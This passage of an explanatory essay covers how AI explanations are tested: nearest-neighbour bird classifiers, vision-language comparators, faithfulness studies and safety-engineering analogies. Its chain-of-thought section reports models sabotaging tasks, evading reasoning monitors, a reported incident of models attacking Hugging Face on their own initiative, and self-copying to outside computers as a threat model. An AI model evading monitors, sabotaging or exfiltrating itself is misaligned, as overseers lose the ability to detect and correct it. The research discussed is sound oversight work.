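The neighbours helped with images unlike the training data, but slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs and birds. The largest gain was on photographs with a sticker designed to make the classifier label them "toaster", and nearly all of it came from the plain vote. On birds, matching patches gave lower accuracy than the plain vote. But EMD-Corr beat the plain vote by more than five points when both used image features that weren't trained on birds, so matching patches may mostly compensate for unsuitable features. Matching patches is also slow. In later measurements for *PCNN*, labelling 1,000 images took the original classifier 9 seconds, EMD-Corr 32 minutes and CHM-Corr nearly two hours.

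### Re-ranking the classifier's answers

These methods don't use the original classifier's probabilities whenever the neighbours vote. PCNN ("probable-class nearest neighbours"), the bird system, instead multiplies those probabilities by the scores of a comparator, S, and leaves the classifier, C, unchanged. S compares the new photograph with one stored photograph of each of C's ten most probable species.

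In an invented example, C gives one species a probability of 0.50 and another 0.40, and S gives them scores of 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.15 and 0.36, so the second species ranks higher. This is because its score from S is 3 times that of the first species, while the first species' probability from C is only 1.25 times that of the second. A comparator score near zero can eliminate even a species to which C gives a high probability.

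To train S to make these comparisons, Nguyen and colleagues paired each training photograph with the ten most similar photographs of the same species as examples of a match. For mismatches, they paired it with the most similar photograph from each wrong species in C's top ten. This turned 5,994 bird photographs into about 114,000 pairs. The mismatches are deliberately difficult, because telling a tern from a hummingbird would teach S little about telling two terns apart. When the team drew the mismatches from random species instead, the full system's accuracy fell from 88.59% to 86.55%.

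They tested the method on birds, cars and dogs, with classifiers from the ResNet family of image networks. For the strongest ResNet classifier in each category, the percentages of correct labels were:

| Images | C alone | S alone | C × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.83 | 87.72 | 88.59 |
| Cars | 89.73 | 89.90 | 91.06 |
| Dogs | 85.82 | 83.39 | 86.31 |

"S alone" means that the system takes its ten candidates from C but ranks them only by S's scores. On dogs, this lowered accuracy by more than two points, but multiplying the scores from C and S produced a small gain. The combination can beat both C and S because they make some different mistakes.

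On birds, the method removed about a fifth of C's errors. The corrected black box was also more accurate than the prototype networks in the same comparison, which all started from the same kind of image network. ProtoPNet reached 81.10% accuracy, and the best of its successors reached 87.00%.

The comparisons made the system about 7.3 times slower, at 65 seconds for 1,000 photographs instead of 9. Most of the ten candidates have almost no chance of being chosen, so the team also tried skipping any species to which C gave less than 1%. This left an average of 2.5 comparisons per photograph, cut the time to 29 seconds, and lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points.

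### Where the improvement comes from

These results might suggest that the stored photographs contain information that the classifier missed. But the improvement depends heavily on the model that compares them. Nguyen and colleagues replaced S with simpler ways of comparing the photographs, and ranked C's ten candidate birds by the resulting scores alone:

| How the system compares the photographs | Correct labels |
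|---|---|
| Matching patches by earth mover's distance, untrained | 54.83% |
| Cosine similarity between C's features, untrained | 60.20% |
| Small network trained on pairs, with C's features fixed | 83.76% |
| The same network, with the features also trained | 87.31% |
| Full comparator | 87.72% |

C alone scored 85.83%, so the comparisons beat it only after training had adapted the image features to the task. The cosine similarity figure is surprisingly low, since a vote among the 20 most similar training images, using the same measure and features, reached 85.46%. It may therefore understate what the untrained features can do. Even so, the small trained network scored more than 23 points higher than cosine similarity with no change to C's features.

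The choice of photographs made much less difference. When the team randomly removed two-thirds of the stored bird photographs after training, accuracy fell from 88.43% to 88.19%. Comparing the input with three photographs of each species instead of one raised accuracy from 88.59% to 88.83%.

The team also combined the comparator trained for their best bird classifier with classifiers it had never been paired with. The weakest of these rose from 60.22% to 83.60%, a gain of 23.38 points. It had reached only 71.09% with a comparator trained specifically for it. The better comparator had started from image features learned on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs, while the weak classifier and its own comparator had started from features learned on more general images. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from adding a model that knew more about birds. S alone scored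 84.38%, so including the weak classifier's probabilities slightly reduced accuracy. Combining the better comparator with a classifier that already scored 87.04% added only 0.10 points.

Supporters of the method can reply that a comparator needs something to compare, and that deciding whether two birds match may be easier to learn than naming 200 species. To test this, researchers could combine C with a second ordinary classifier that has the same features, training data and amount of computation but doesn't use the stored photographs. If this pair improved as much as C combined with the comparator, the stored photographs would explain little of the improvement.

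A large gain in accuracy also doesn't mean that the explanation is complete. In the invented case, a user can see that scores of 0.3 and 0.9 overturned a lead of 0.50 to 0.40, but not why C preferred the first species or which features of the bird led S to output 0.9, because both are neural networks. The team found that the photographs helped users judge the system's labels, but this doesn't show that the photographs explain the prediction.

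### Vision-language models as comparators

More recent systems use a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text and outputs text, to make the comparison. *Neural Catalog* (2025) uses stored photographs to help choose candidate species for such a model. It searches written summaries of species, adds the similarity between the new photograph and stored ones to each candidate's text score, and gives the model the new photograph and the summaries of the best candidates.

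In *Surely Large Multimodal Models (Don’t) Excel in Visual Species Recognition?*, Liu, Basu and colleagues (2025) gave the model the stored photographs themselves. They first trained an ordinary classifier on 16 photographs of each species, then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, to choose among the classifier's five most probable species. Qwen had no training for this task, and on its own it named only 21% of the species correctly. The researchers added information to the prompt in stages, which shows what each kind contributed. The table gives percentages of correct labels.

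| Information given to the model | Birds | Insects | Weeds | Molluscs | Fungi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (classifier alone) | 58.2 | 63.8 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 29.9 |
| Names of the five species | 63.8 | 40.1 | 81.3 | 46.9 | 16.2 |
| Names and example photographs | 68.9 | 61.1 | 88.6 | 56.4 | 27.7 |
| The same, plus the classifier's probabilities | 70.2 | 67.4 | 88.5 | 63.4 | 29.5 |
| The same, with an instruction to rank all five | 69.4 | 70.5 | 87.7 | 69.2 | 31.1 |

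This is better evidence for the value of the examples than the PCNN results, because the same model answered with and without them. Adding photographs helped by 5 to 21 points in all five groups. But with only names and photographs, the model still did worse than the classifier on insects, molluscs and fungi. It also needed the classifier's probabilities, much as PCNN does better when it multiplies by C's probabilities. The final version raised average accuracy from 59.2% to 65.6%. Checking 4,000 bird photographs took about 8 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 7 seconds each.

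The same vision-language model did badly in a harder test in *DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a library of 10,000 species, retrieved the 16 species most similar to each new photograph, and gave the model four example photographs of each. Without further training, the model chose correctly 24.87% of the time, while always choosing the most similar species would have been right 34.64% of the time. The untrained model's accuracy generally fell with more evidence, from 32.75% with four species and one photograph of each to 21.62% with 32 species and four photographs of each. Several differences from the earlier experiment could explain the poor result. There were more candidates, the model did not receive a classifier's probabilities, and it could answer that the species was new, which gave it another way to be wrong.

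Wang and colleagues then trained the model on about 77,000 written comparisons, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions. Accuracy with 16 species rose to 60.07%. Extra examples now helped, raising accuracy from 44.45% with the smallest set to 61.63% with the largest. As with the bird comparator, the stored photographs were most useful after a model had learned to compare them.

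Training cannot help a system choose a species that is missing from its list. PCNN must pick one of ten, so when the correct species isn't among them, it returns a wrong label and a stored photograph to support it. The option to answer that a species is new is supposed to prevent this. Wang and colleagues tested this option with images of things not in the library. The trained model rejected nearly all the cars and aircraft, but only 49.4% of the flowers and 15.6% of the butterflies. For the other butterflies, it chose a species from the library, so the user would have seen photographs of the wrong butterfly as evidence.

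## Reading the written reasoning a model relies on

A language model can revise its first guess by writing out some reasoning and then answering with that text in its input. Many of the people who oversee such models want to read this reasoning. They argue that it is useful evidence, especially on tasks the model can't do without writing, though they don't expect it to fully explain how the model reached its answer.

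Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) propose automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of harmful intent, so that developers can block or review what the model does next. Their position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, has contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations. They accept that the chain of thought leaves things out and that monitors will miss some misbehaviour. But models that misbehave often write down what they are doing, as in "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that checked only the transfer might classify it as an ordinary payment.

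Incomplete reasoning is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. Suppose a model sabotages 1% of its tasks and its reasoning reveals the sabotage in 40% of those cases. A monitor flags all of these, along with 0.1% of honest tasks. A flagged task then has an 80% chance of being sabotage, so it is worth having a person review it. An unflagged task still has a 0.6% chance, not far below the 1% rate across all tasks. Korbak and colleagues also warn that when a model could have done a task without writing out its reasoning, harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety.

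Written reasoning can also help people work out what went wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford thinks investigators had few ways to reconstruct the attack other than reading the models' chains of thought (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers consider monitorability when they build and release models. It warns that technical and commercial pressures could destroy monitorability.

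### Before or after the answer

Whether the text can affect the answer depends first on the order in which the model writes them. As before, let x be the input, y the answer and e the explanation.

A model that predicts and then explains takes an input x, draws an answer y from p(y | x), and then draws an explanation e from p(e | x, y). This explanation is post-hoc, so it can't change that answer. It could still influence the model's next answer in the same conversation, because it would then be part of the input.

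A model that samples an explanation e before its prediction y usually still has the question as input, so it may not need the explanation. Engineers can instead give only the explanation to a second model that makes the prediction, much as the predictor of beer ratings received only the selected words.

Chain of thought also comes before the answer, but it is closer to rough working than to a justification, and may contain intermediate results, abandoned attempts and corrections. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Korbak and colleagues compare the resulting text to the model's internal activations, because training shapes both mostly through their effect on the answer. They trust this text more than the reasoning an ordinary model writes on request, because training pushes that reasoning, like the rest of the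 model's output, to look helpful and harmless. This advantage depends on how developers train the reasoning model.

One response can include both kinds of text. A reasoning model may write several pages of reasoning, give its answer, and then add a short, clearer explanation for the user.

### Learning to explain changes the predictor

An explanation that comes after the answer can still affect predictions through training. In self-rationalization, one model learns to produce both the answer and a reason for it. If the answer comes first, training minimises

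−log p(y | x) − log p(e | x, y).

The first term rewards the correct answer and the second rewards a reason like the ones people wrote. Both probabilities depend on the same weights, so learning to write better reasons also changes how the model answers. Switching off the explanations after training would not undo that change.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether the change is an improvement. One of their tasks was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "sleeping" appeared unusually often in contradictions, so a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it saw the word. Human-written reasons might discourage such shortcuts because they are about what the sentences mean. For example, one reason is that a family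 can't play in the tide and sit down to dinner at the same time.

The researchers trained six models from three families, with 140 million to 774 million parameters, both with and without human-written reasons. All the self-rationalizing models gave the answer before the reasons. The other task was answering multiple-choice commonsense questions.

They measured reliance on shortcuts in two ways. For the sentence pairs, they used challenge sets that experts had designed to make common shortcuts fail. For both tasks, they also picked out the ordinary test questions on which shortcuts give the wrong answer. In the common-sense training data, for instance, options containing "fountain" were correct unusually often, so a question with "fountain" in a wrong option counted as hard.

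With little training data, the reasons often helped on the sentence pairs. With 1,000 training examples, the reasons raised BART-large's accuracy from 84.6% to 85.7% on the whole test and from 73.8% to 75.9% on the hard questions. With more data, up to 100,000 examples, the reasons tended to make the models rely more on shortcuts, although BART-large was an exception. The common-sense results were more mixed. Within each model family, the reasons generally helped the larger model more or hurt it less.

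The content of the reasons also mattered. When the researchers shuffled them, so that each example came with another example's reason, BART-large's accuracy on the hard sentence pairs fell by about 2.5 points instead of rising by 2. On the common-sense questions, reasons for the right option raised the model's accuracy by 2.2 points, while reasons against the other options lowered it by 4.1. The hard sets had fewer than 400 questions each, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

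These results show that a developer who adds explanations to the training data may get a model that predicts differently, and sometimes one that is right for worse reasons. They don't show whether reasoning makes a current model more or less accurate, because these models are tiny by current standards and none of them reasoned before answering.

### Why some tasks need written steps

There is a more general argument about when text before the answer should help. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce text one token at a time by passing the input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results only from lower layers, at the current token or earlier ones, so information never moves back down the stack during a pass. The model can return a result from the top to the bottom only by writing a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. The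 text therefore works as a memory for intermediate results.

Suppose a puzzle has 50 steps, each depending on the result of the one before, and a model can complete at most 10 steps in one pass. The model has to write down at least four intermediate results, after steps 10, 20, 30 and 40, before it can give the answer. If it writes them in ordinary language, a reader can check them.

A long task doesn't always need written steps, because a model can do many calculations at once. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but if the model adds them in pairs, it has 512 numbers after one round, 256 after two and the total after ten. The argument applies to tasks with a long chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

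Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this idea precise. They break a model's computation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and mark the points where it produces something a person can read. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between two such points, in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same thing. Nobody can usually find that circuit, so they calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the bound is

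4,370 + 8 · log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 4,490, and doubling the length would add only 8. The 27-billion-parameter version has a bound of 11,662, or 2.6 times the depth with roughly 27 times as many parameters. Making an ordinary transformer bigger therefore does relatively little to lengthen the chains it can complete without writing.

These bounds count arithmetic operations, and nobody knows how many of those make up one step of a plan, so an overseer can't use them to determine whether a particular task needs written reasoning. The theoretical support also depends on widely believed conjectures. If they hold, some problems, including a form of planning, have no shallow solution even with a great deal of parallel computation.

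To get from this argument to a useful monitor, an overseer needs four premises:

1. The harmful behaviour takes more step-by-step reasoning than the model can do without writing.
2. The model has no other way to carry out such long chains of reasoning.
3. The words mean roughly the same to the model as to the reader.
4. The part of the reasoning that reveals the harm is in the text.

Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst risks would probably require long reasoning. For example, a model secretly copying itself to outside computers would need to plan and take care to avoid detection. They add that other harmful actions may need little reasoning, especially as people trust AI systems with more important tasks. Models tend to use words as people do because they first learn language by predicting human writing, although later training could weaken this habit. The last premise, that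 the incriminating part of the reasoning appears in the text, is the least secure, because a hard task guarantees only that some of the reasoning does.

Some evidence suggests that the argument works in practice. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) cite earlier experiments in which models struggled to evade monitors when the task required written reasoning. To measure how readable such reasoning normally is, they took difficult questions in science, mathematics and other subjects that five reasoning models had answered correctly, and had another model grade each chain of thought. It graded legibility, meaning whether a person could follow the text, and coverage, meaning whether the text contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and average coverage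 from 95.3% to 99.4%.

High coverage means a reader could reach the answer from the text, but it doesn't prove the model did. A model that remembered the answer to a famous problem and then wrote out a textbook proof would get the highest coverage score. Emmons and colleagues chose hard questions partly to make this less likely. They looked only at correct answers and ordinary behaviour, and they recommend separate tests for models that try to hide their reasoning.

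### What models can do without writing

Models need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improve. *Frontier AI models show rapid growth in internal reasoning capabilities*, PulseAugur's summary of a research paper called *Think Fast*, reports that the length of task the best models can complete 50% of the time without a chain of thought has doubled every year for six years. That length is just over 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, and the researchers project that it could reach 25 minutes by 2030.

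A change in architecture could shrink the set faster. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of its Astra model. The technique passes internal states through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can take more steps before it writes anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

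It matters a great deal how long a chain of reasoning a model can carry out without writing it down. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as putting this depth for the company's current leading models "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A design that passes internal states from each token to the next, with no words in between, could extend the unwritten chain across the whole text. Sheffield and colleagues propose that companies report a version of opaque serial depth that treats a token as readable only if the model learned its meaning from human-understandable material and still uses it as that kind of material. By this measure, depth has grown slowly in models whose weights are public.

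Developers can calculate the measure before they train a model, which makes it useful for deciding what to build. Because it is calculated that early, it doesn't account for most of what later training does to the text. A model could therefore have a low score and still write reasoning that nobody can follow.

In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes mainly from tests that instructed the models to try. OpenAI suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* stresses that Astra can do much more without a chain of thought than OpenAI's earlier model Sol, and that monitoring is substantially less effective as a result. The two accounts are compatible, because monitoring may still work best on tasks where a model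 needs to write out its reasoning, even as the number of such tasks falls.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

Researchers can also test a model's written reasons without knowing whether they affected its answer. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. The model answered a question about the first case and explained its answer, in an order that the researchers varied at random. Five other models then predicted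 its answer for the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure of success was

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which cut wrong predictions by about 35%. Explanations from all 18 models reduced wrong predictions, by 11% to 37% overall and by roughly a third for the best models. These are net reductions, so the explanations may have corrected more predictions than this while making some correct ones wrong.

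One pair of cases shows how an explanation can help predict a model's answers. GPT-5.2 predicted that an employee would soon leave, and its explanation gave their recent hiring as the main reason. In the second case, the employee had been there longer and had more education. All five predictors who saw this explanation correctly inferred that GPT-5.2 would change its answer. When they instead saw Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation for the same original answer, which mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education, all five got it wrong.

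Such swaps are an important control because any sensible explanation might help a predictor. Across the five model families, a model's own explanations helped more than those of outside models that had given the same answer, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations reduced wrong predictions by 35.9%, and the substitutes reduced them by 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, but in this family, explanations from models with no access to the original model's workings provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

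Explanations reduced the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. They raised accuracy by about 5 points for the two strongest predictors and by 11 or 12 for the others, so an overseer who already predicts a model well may learn less from its explanations.

Mayne and colleagues concede that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them, though some of these predictions might have been wrong anyway. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, where they reduced wrong predictions by an average of 6%, compared with 43%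 on a diabetes dataset. For Gemma 3 12B, explanations of moral choices increased wrong predictions by 30%.

This is good evidence that explanations are often informative, but it doesn't support the argument from necessity. Mayne and colleagues compared the two kinds of text from the Qwen 3 models and found that short explanations for the user were more helpful than raw chains of thought, which were about five times as long. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) likewise found that explanations helped both people and language models predict the answers of older models such as GPT-4. Chain of thought had no clear advantage over reasons given after the answer. Text can therefore help predict a model's behaviour even if it didn't affect the model's answer, and text that did affect the answer may be harder to use.

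Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a similar test on three tools that explain a model's behaviour by reading its internal activations. They first searched for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to a wide range of prompts, mostly from real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but only once in 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers then asked another model to predict whether particular edits would change behaviours like this one. The tools did not improve the predictions, but they don't produce a model's own written reasons, so the result doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues' findings. Training a model to predict how such edits would affect its own behaviour substantially improved its predictions,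 while training models to explain their behaviour gave mixed results.

A model can also show that it understands its own decision by editing the input so that its answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on film reviews and sentence pairs with ten models, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse the label, and then labelled the edited version. The edit couldn't affect the first answer because it came afterwards. Larger models reversed their own labels far more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the success rate.

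Part of this may be general competence. A model that changes "brilliant" to "dreadful" in a film review will probably reverse its own label, but the same edit would reverse most other models' labels too. A comparison with edits by other models would help separate editing skill from self-knowledge, but Kalyvas and colleagues did not report one. Mayne and colleagues also found no clear relationship between size and helpful explanations among the proprietary models they tested.

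Kalyvas and colleagues tried to get better explanations by telling the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important, but they reversed the models' labels less often, so the explanations had become more plausible and less faithful.

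## Treating the explanation as another component to verify

Kalyvas and colleagues' more plausible edits were less faithful, but nobody could have learned this just by reading them. The team had to give each edited text back to the model that wrote it. Some researchers think that any explanation that helps to produce an answer is part of the system, so an overseer should test it before relying on it, as engineers do with other parts.

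The argument has four premises:

1. The explanation may not determine the prediction. Other information can reach the answer by another route, so the stated reasons could change while the answer stays the same.
2. The explanation may carry hidden information. The predictor may use something in it that a reader can't see.
3. The explanation may share the model's errors, and so look most convincing on the inputs where the model is wrong.
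4. Training shapes the explanation towards whatever it rewards, such as correct answers or text that people like. An accurate account of the decision may earn no reward.

If any of these premises is true of a system, its explanations can look right and still mislead. Reading the explanations won't show the overseer which premises are true, so the overseer has to test the premises.

As stated, the first three premises are rather easy to grant. A thermometer may also be wrong, and few people test one before each use. The argument is convincing only if the faults are common or serious, which experiments would have to show. It also depends on what "relying" means. A hospital that adds a model's reasons to its doctors' usual checks risks some false reassurance. If it drops the second opinion because the reasons look good, it needs much better evidence that they are reliable.

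### The system now includes the explainer

The bird classifier produced the label "indigo bunting" on its own, so explaining that label only required explaining one network. After the comparator changed it to "lazuli bunting", the label depended on two networks, a set of stored photographs and the rule that multiplies the scores. Explaining or testing the classifier alone is no longer enough to account for the label.

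In an invented example, a classifier labels 860 of 1,000 photographs correctly and includes the right species in its top ten for 990. A comparator then re-ranks the top ten, which corrects 40 labels and makes 14 correct ones wrong, so the full system labels 886 correctly. An auditor who tested only the classifier would count those 14 photographs as successes.

Safety engineers have a way of accounting for this. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, separates two ways in which a protective function can fall short:

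actual risk reduction = maximum reduction − reduction lost when it fails to act − risk added when it acts wrongly.

Counting every wrong label equally, the comparator could have removed 130 errors. It missed 90 of them and added 14 new ones, for a net reduction of 26. A post-hoc explanation can mislead its reader, but only an explanation in the prediction path can also make the label wrong, which is another reason to test such explanations.

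Asking a language model for a reason can change its answer. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's explanation of its own decision can be faithful only if the decision is separate from the explaining. But "label this review" and "label this review and explain why" are different inputs, and a model may answer them differently, even when it gives the answer before the reason, because the request for a reason is already in the input. The wording of the request also matters. In a small test in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), asking a model to go through the signs of sentiment one by one cut its accuracy on 100 examples from 95% to 76%.

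So if a hospital tests a model without asking it for reasons, but asks for them in actual use, its test results belong to a different system. The hospital can fix this by testing the model with the same request that staff will use.

### What a test would have to show

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that the usual tests of faithfulness do not suit language models. Most of these tests change part of the input, such as the words the explanation marks as important, and check whether the answer changes. The paper gives three objections, each to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified as underlying these tests.

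The tests assume that the same model reasons the same way each time, but a language model can give different answers to identical input. If it answers "yes" 70% of the time, two runs will disagree 42% of the time even without an edit. The tests also assume that similar inputs get similar treatment, but removing a comma can change a model's answer. Finally, they assume that parts of the input contribute separately and that removing an important part will change the answer. A model may still call a review positive after someone deletes every word expressing a feeling, because it falls back on what it learned in training.

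Not all of these objections justify abandoning the tests. Repeated runs and harmless control edits can address much of the first two. In the third case, an explanation that attributes the prediction to the deleted words appears to be wrong, and Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that reading. They also leave out tests of whether an explanation helps someone predict the model, which depend less on deleting words.

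They propose treating a model's reasons as arguments for a person to evaluate. A medical model, for instance, could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They still hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which seems too strong for this use, because a doctor can look up the blood test that the model cites, much as the user in Fok and Weld's example could trace the path through the maze.

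Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, apply the demand for testing to written reasoning. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 on medicine. They argue that nobody should treat it as sufficient for this without further verification, and they set three conditions for calling it faithful:

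- The steps must follow sound rules of reasoning.
- The answer must depend on them. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- The text must disclose the relevant causes of the answer. Suppose a model is adding the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13, and the question includes a false hint that they come to 32. If the model copies 32 without mentioning the hint, it has left out the cause.

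The first condition fits badly with the usual meaning of faithfulness. If a model adds the sides incorrectly and writes down the sum it got, it has reported its reasoning accurately. An overseer would want that report, but it fails Barez and colleagues' definition because the arithmetic is wrong.

The third condition is the most disputed. Zaman and Srivastava, who separate incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, reply that a line of text must leave out some of the computation spread across a network. Barez and colleagues also don't require an explanation to match the network step by step. Which omissions matter is still disputed, and probably depends on what the explanation is used for. Someone predicting what the model will do without the hint needs to know about the hint, but may not need to know how the network does addition.

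Barez and colleagues suggest three kinds of test. An outsider can delete or reword a step in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, although the model may behave oddly just because the altered text is so unlike its training data. A developer can train a second model to distinguish the reasoning that produced an answer from plausible fakes. Researchers with access to the network can alter the internal activity associated with a step. All three can provide evidence that the written reasoning affected the answer, but none can establish that it left out nothing important.

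### What banks do

US banks use statistical models to estimate risks, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and sometimes adjust the results with another component. For 15 years, the main guidance on checking such models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve replaced it in April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators.

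The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A trained comparator that adjusts default estimates would seem to qualify as a model or part of one, but a simple sum or fixed rule without such theory would not. If a bank customises a vendor's model, validation under the guidance includes evaluating the adjustments. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

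Under the guidance, the people who challenge the model should be experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to get it changed. They needn't work in a separate department, because the rigour of the review matters more than how the organisation is structured. Banks should also consider models together, since shared data or assumptions can make several go wrong at once, which is the concern behind the third premise.

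This guidance doesn't require a bank to validate the component, however. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators state that the guidance is not enforceable, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They also exclude generative AI from it, so it doesn't cover a language model's written reasons for refusing a loan. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a planned request for information about banks' use of such systems. Banking practice therefore supports testing a component like the comparator, but so far offers little guidance on written reasoning.

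### Keeping protection separate

Engineers face a similar question in a chemical plant, where a control system keeps a reactor's pressure within its normal range and a protective system shuts the reactor down if the pressure rises too high. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems. A draft of its first edition (IEC, 1997) lets engineers leave the control system outside the safety requirements if they keep it "separate and independent" from the protective system, identify its foreseeable dangerous failures and support its claimed failure rate with data. They also may not claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If they can't meet these conditions, they must treat the control system as safety-related and apply the standard to it.

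Under an equivalent rule for explanations, an overseer could count an explanation as separate protection only if it was not used in making the prediction and met the other tests of independence. Otherwise, the overseer would have to verify the predictor and the explanation together, to the standard the protection required.

The draft also sets conditions for counting protective systems as independent. They must use different methods and types of equipment and be physically separate. They must not share procedures for operation, maintenance or testing, or any part whose failure could disable them all. If they don't meet every condition, engineers need an analysis showing that a joint failure is sufficiently unlikely.

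This is because engineers multiply the failure rates of systems they treat as independent to estimate how often both will fail, and the estimate is too low when the systems tend to fail together, as in the example of the backlit photographs. The bird comparator would not meet several of the conditions, since it is also a neural network and started from the classifier's image features. Analyzing how often the two networks err together might still show that the comparator adds enough protection for a particular use.

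Engineers sometimes combine control and protection anyway. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry guide, says that running both on one controller may have advantages, but warns that it may require "significant additional organisational and technical measures". One reason to separate them is that plants change their control systems far more often than their safety systems, and a change to one shouldn't disturb the other. A language model that both answers and explains has no such separation, so training it to answer better may also change how it explains, and the developer would have to test the explanations again.

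### Who checks the check?

One objection is that if an explanation needs a test, the test may need one too, and so on without end. Barez and colleagues face this problem with their second model for detecting fake reasoning. They concede that such verifiers struggle with unfamiliar reasoning and may be unfaithful themselves.

The usual reply is that a check can be simpler than what it checks, or easier to test. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. In the reactor, the protective system may only have to compare a pressure reading with a limit. Lundteigen's university text *Functional Safety* (2026) explains that IEC 61508 restricts safety functions so that they stay simple enough for engineers to verify fully. An independent reviewer, often from an outside company, then assesses the work. Lundteigen adds that the current edition,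 from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions, partly because nobody can review a trained network as they would ordinary code.

Some predictions can be checked against facts about the world, without another model to interpret the result. A bank can compare its predictions with the loans that defaulted, though it may have to wait years.

Simple checks also catch fewer kinds of problems. An operator can't use a pressure limit to find out whether the reaction is producing the right chemical. Similarly, an overseer can easily delete a paragraph of reasoning and ask again, but can't as easily find out what the paragraph omitted. The bird comparator is hardly simpler than the classifier, but it is easy to test on pairs of photographs whose species are known. To find out whether it works as a check, testers would need to include many photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

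A complex component can also become easier to trust. Lundteigen recounts that in the 1980s many engineers doubted whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems, because relays were easier to understand and software faults could stay hidden for years. Industry eventually accepted the controllers, with restrictions on programming languages and certified tools. Neural networks may be harder to trust, but the regress doesn't rule out similar progress.

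### How the other views can answer

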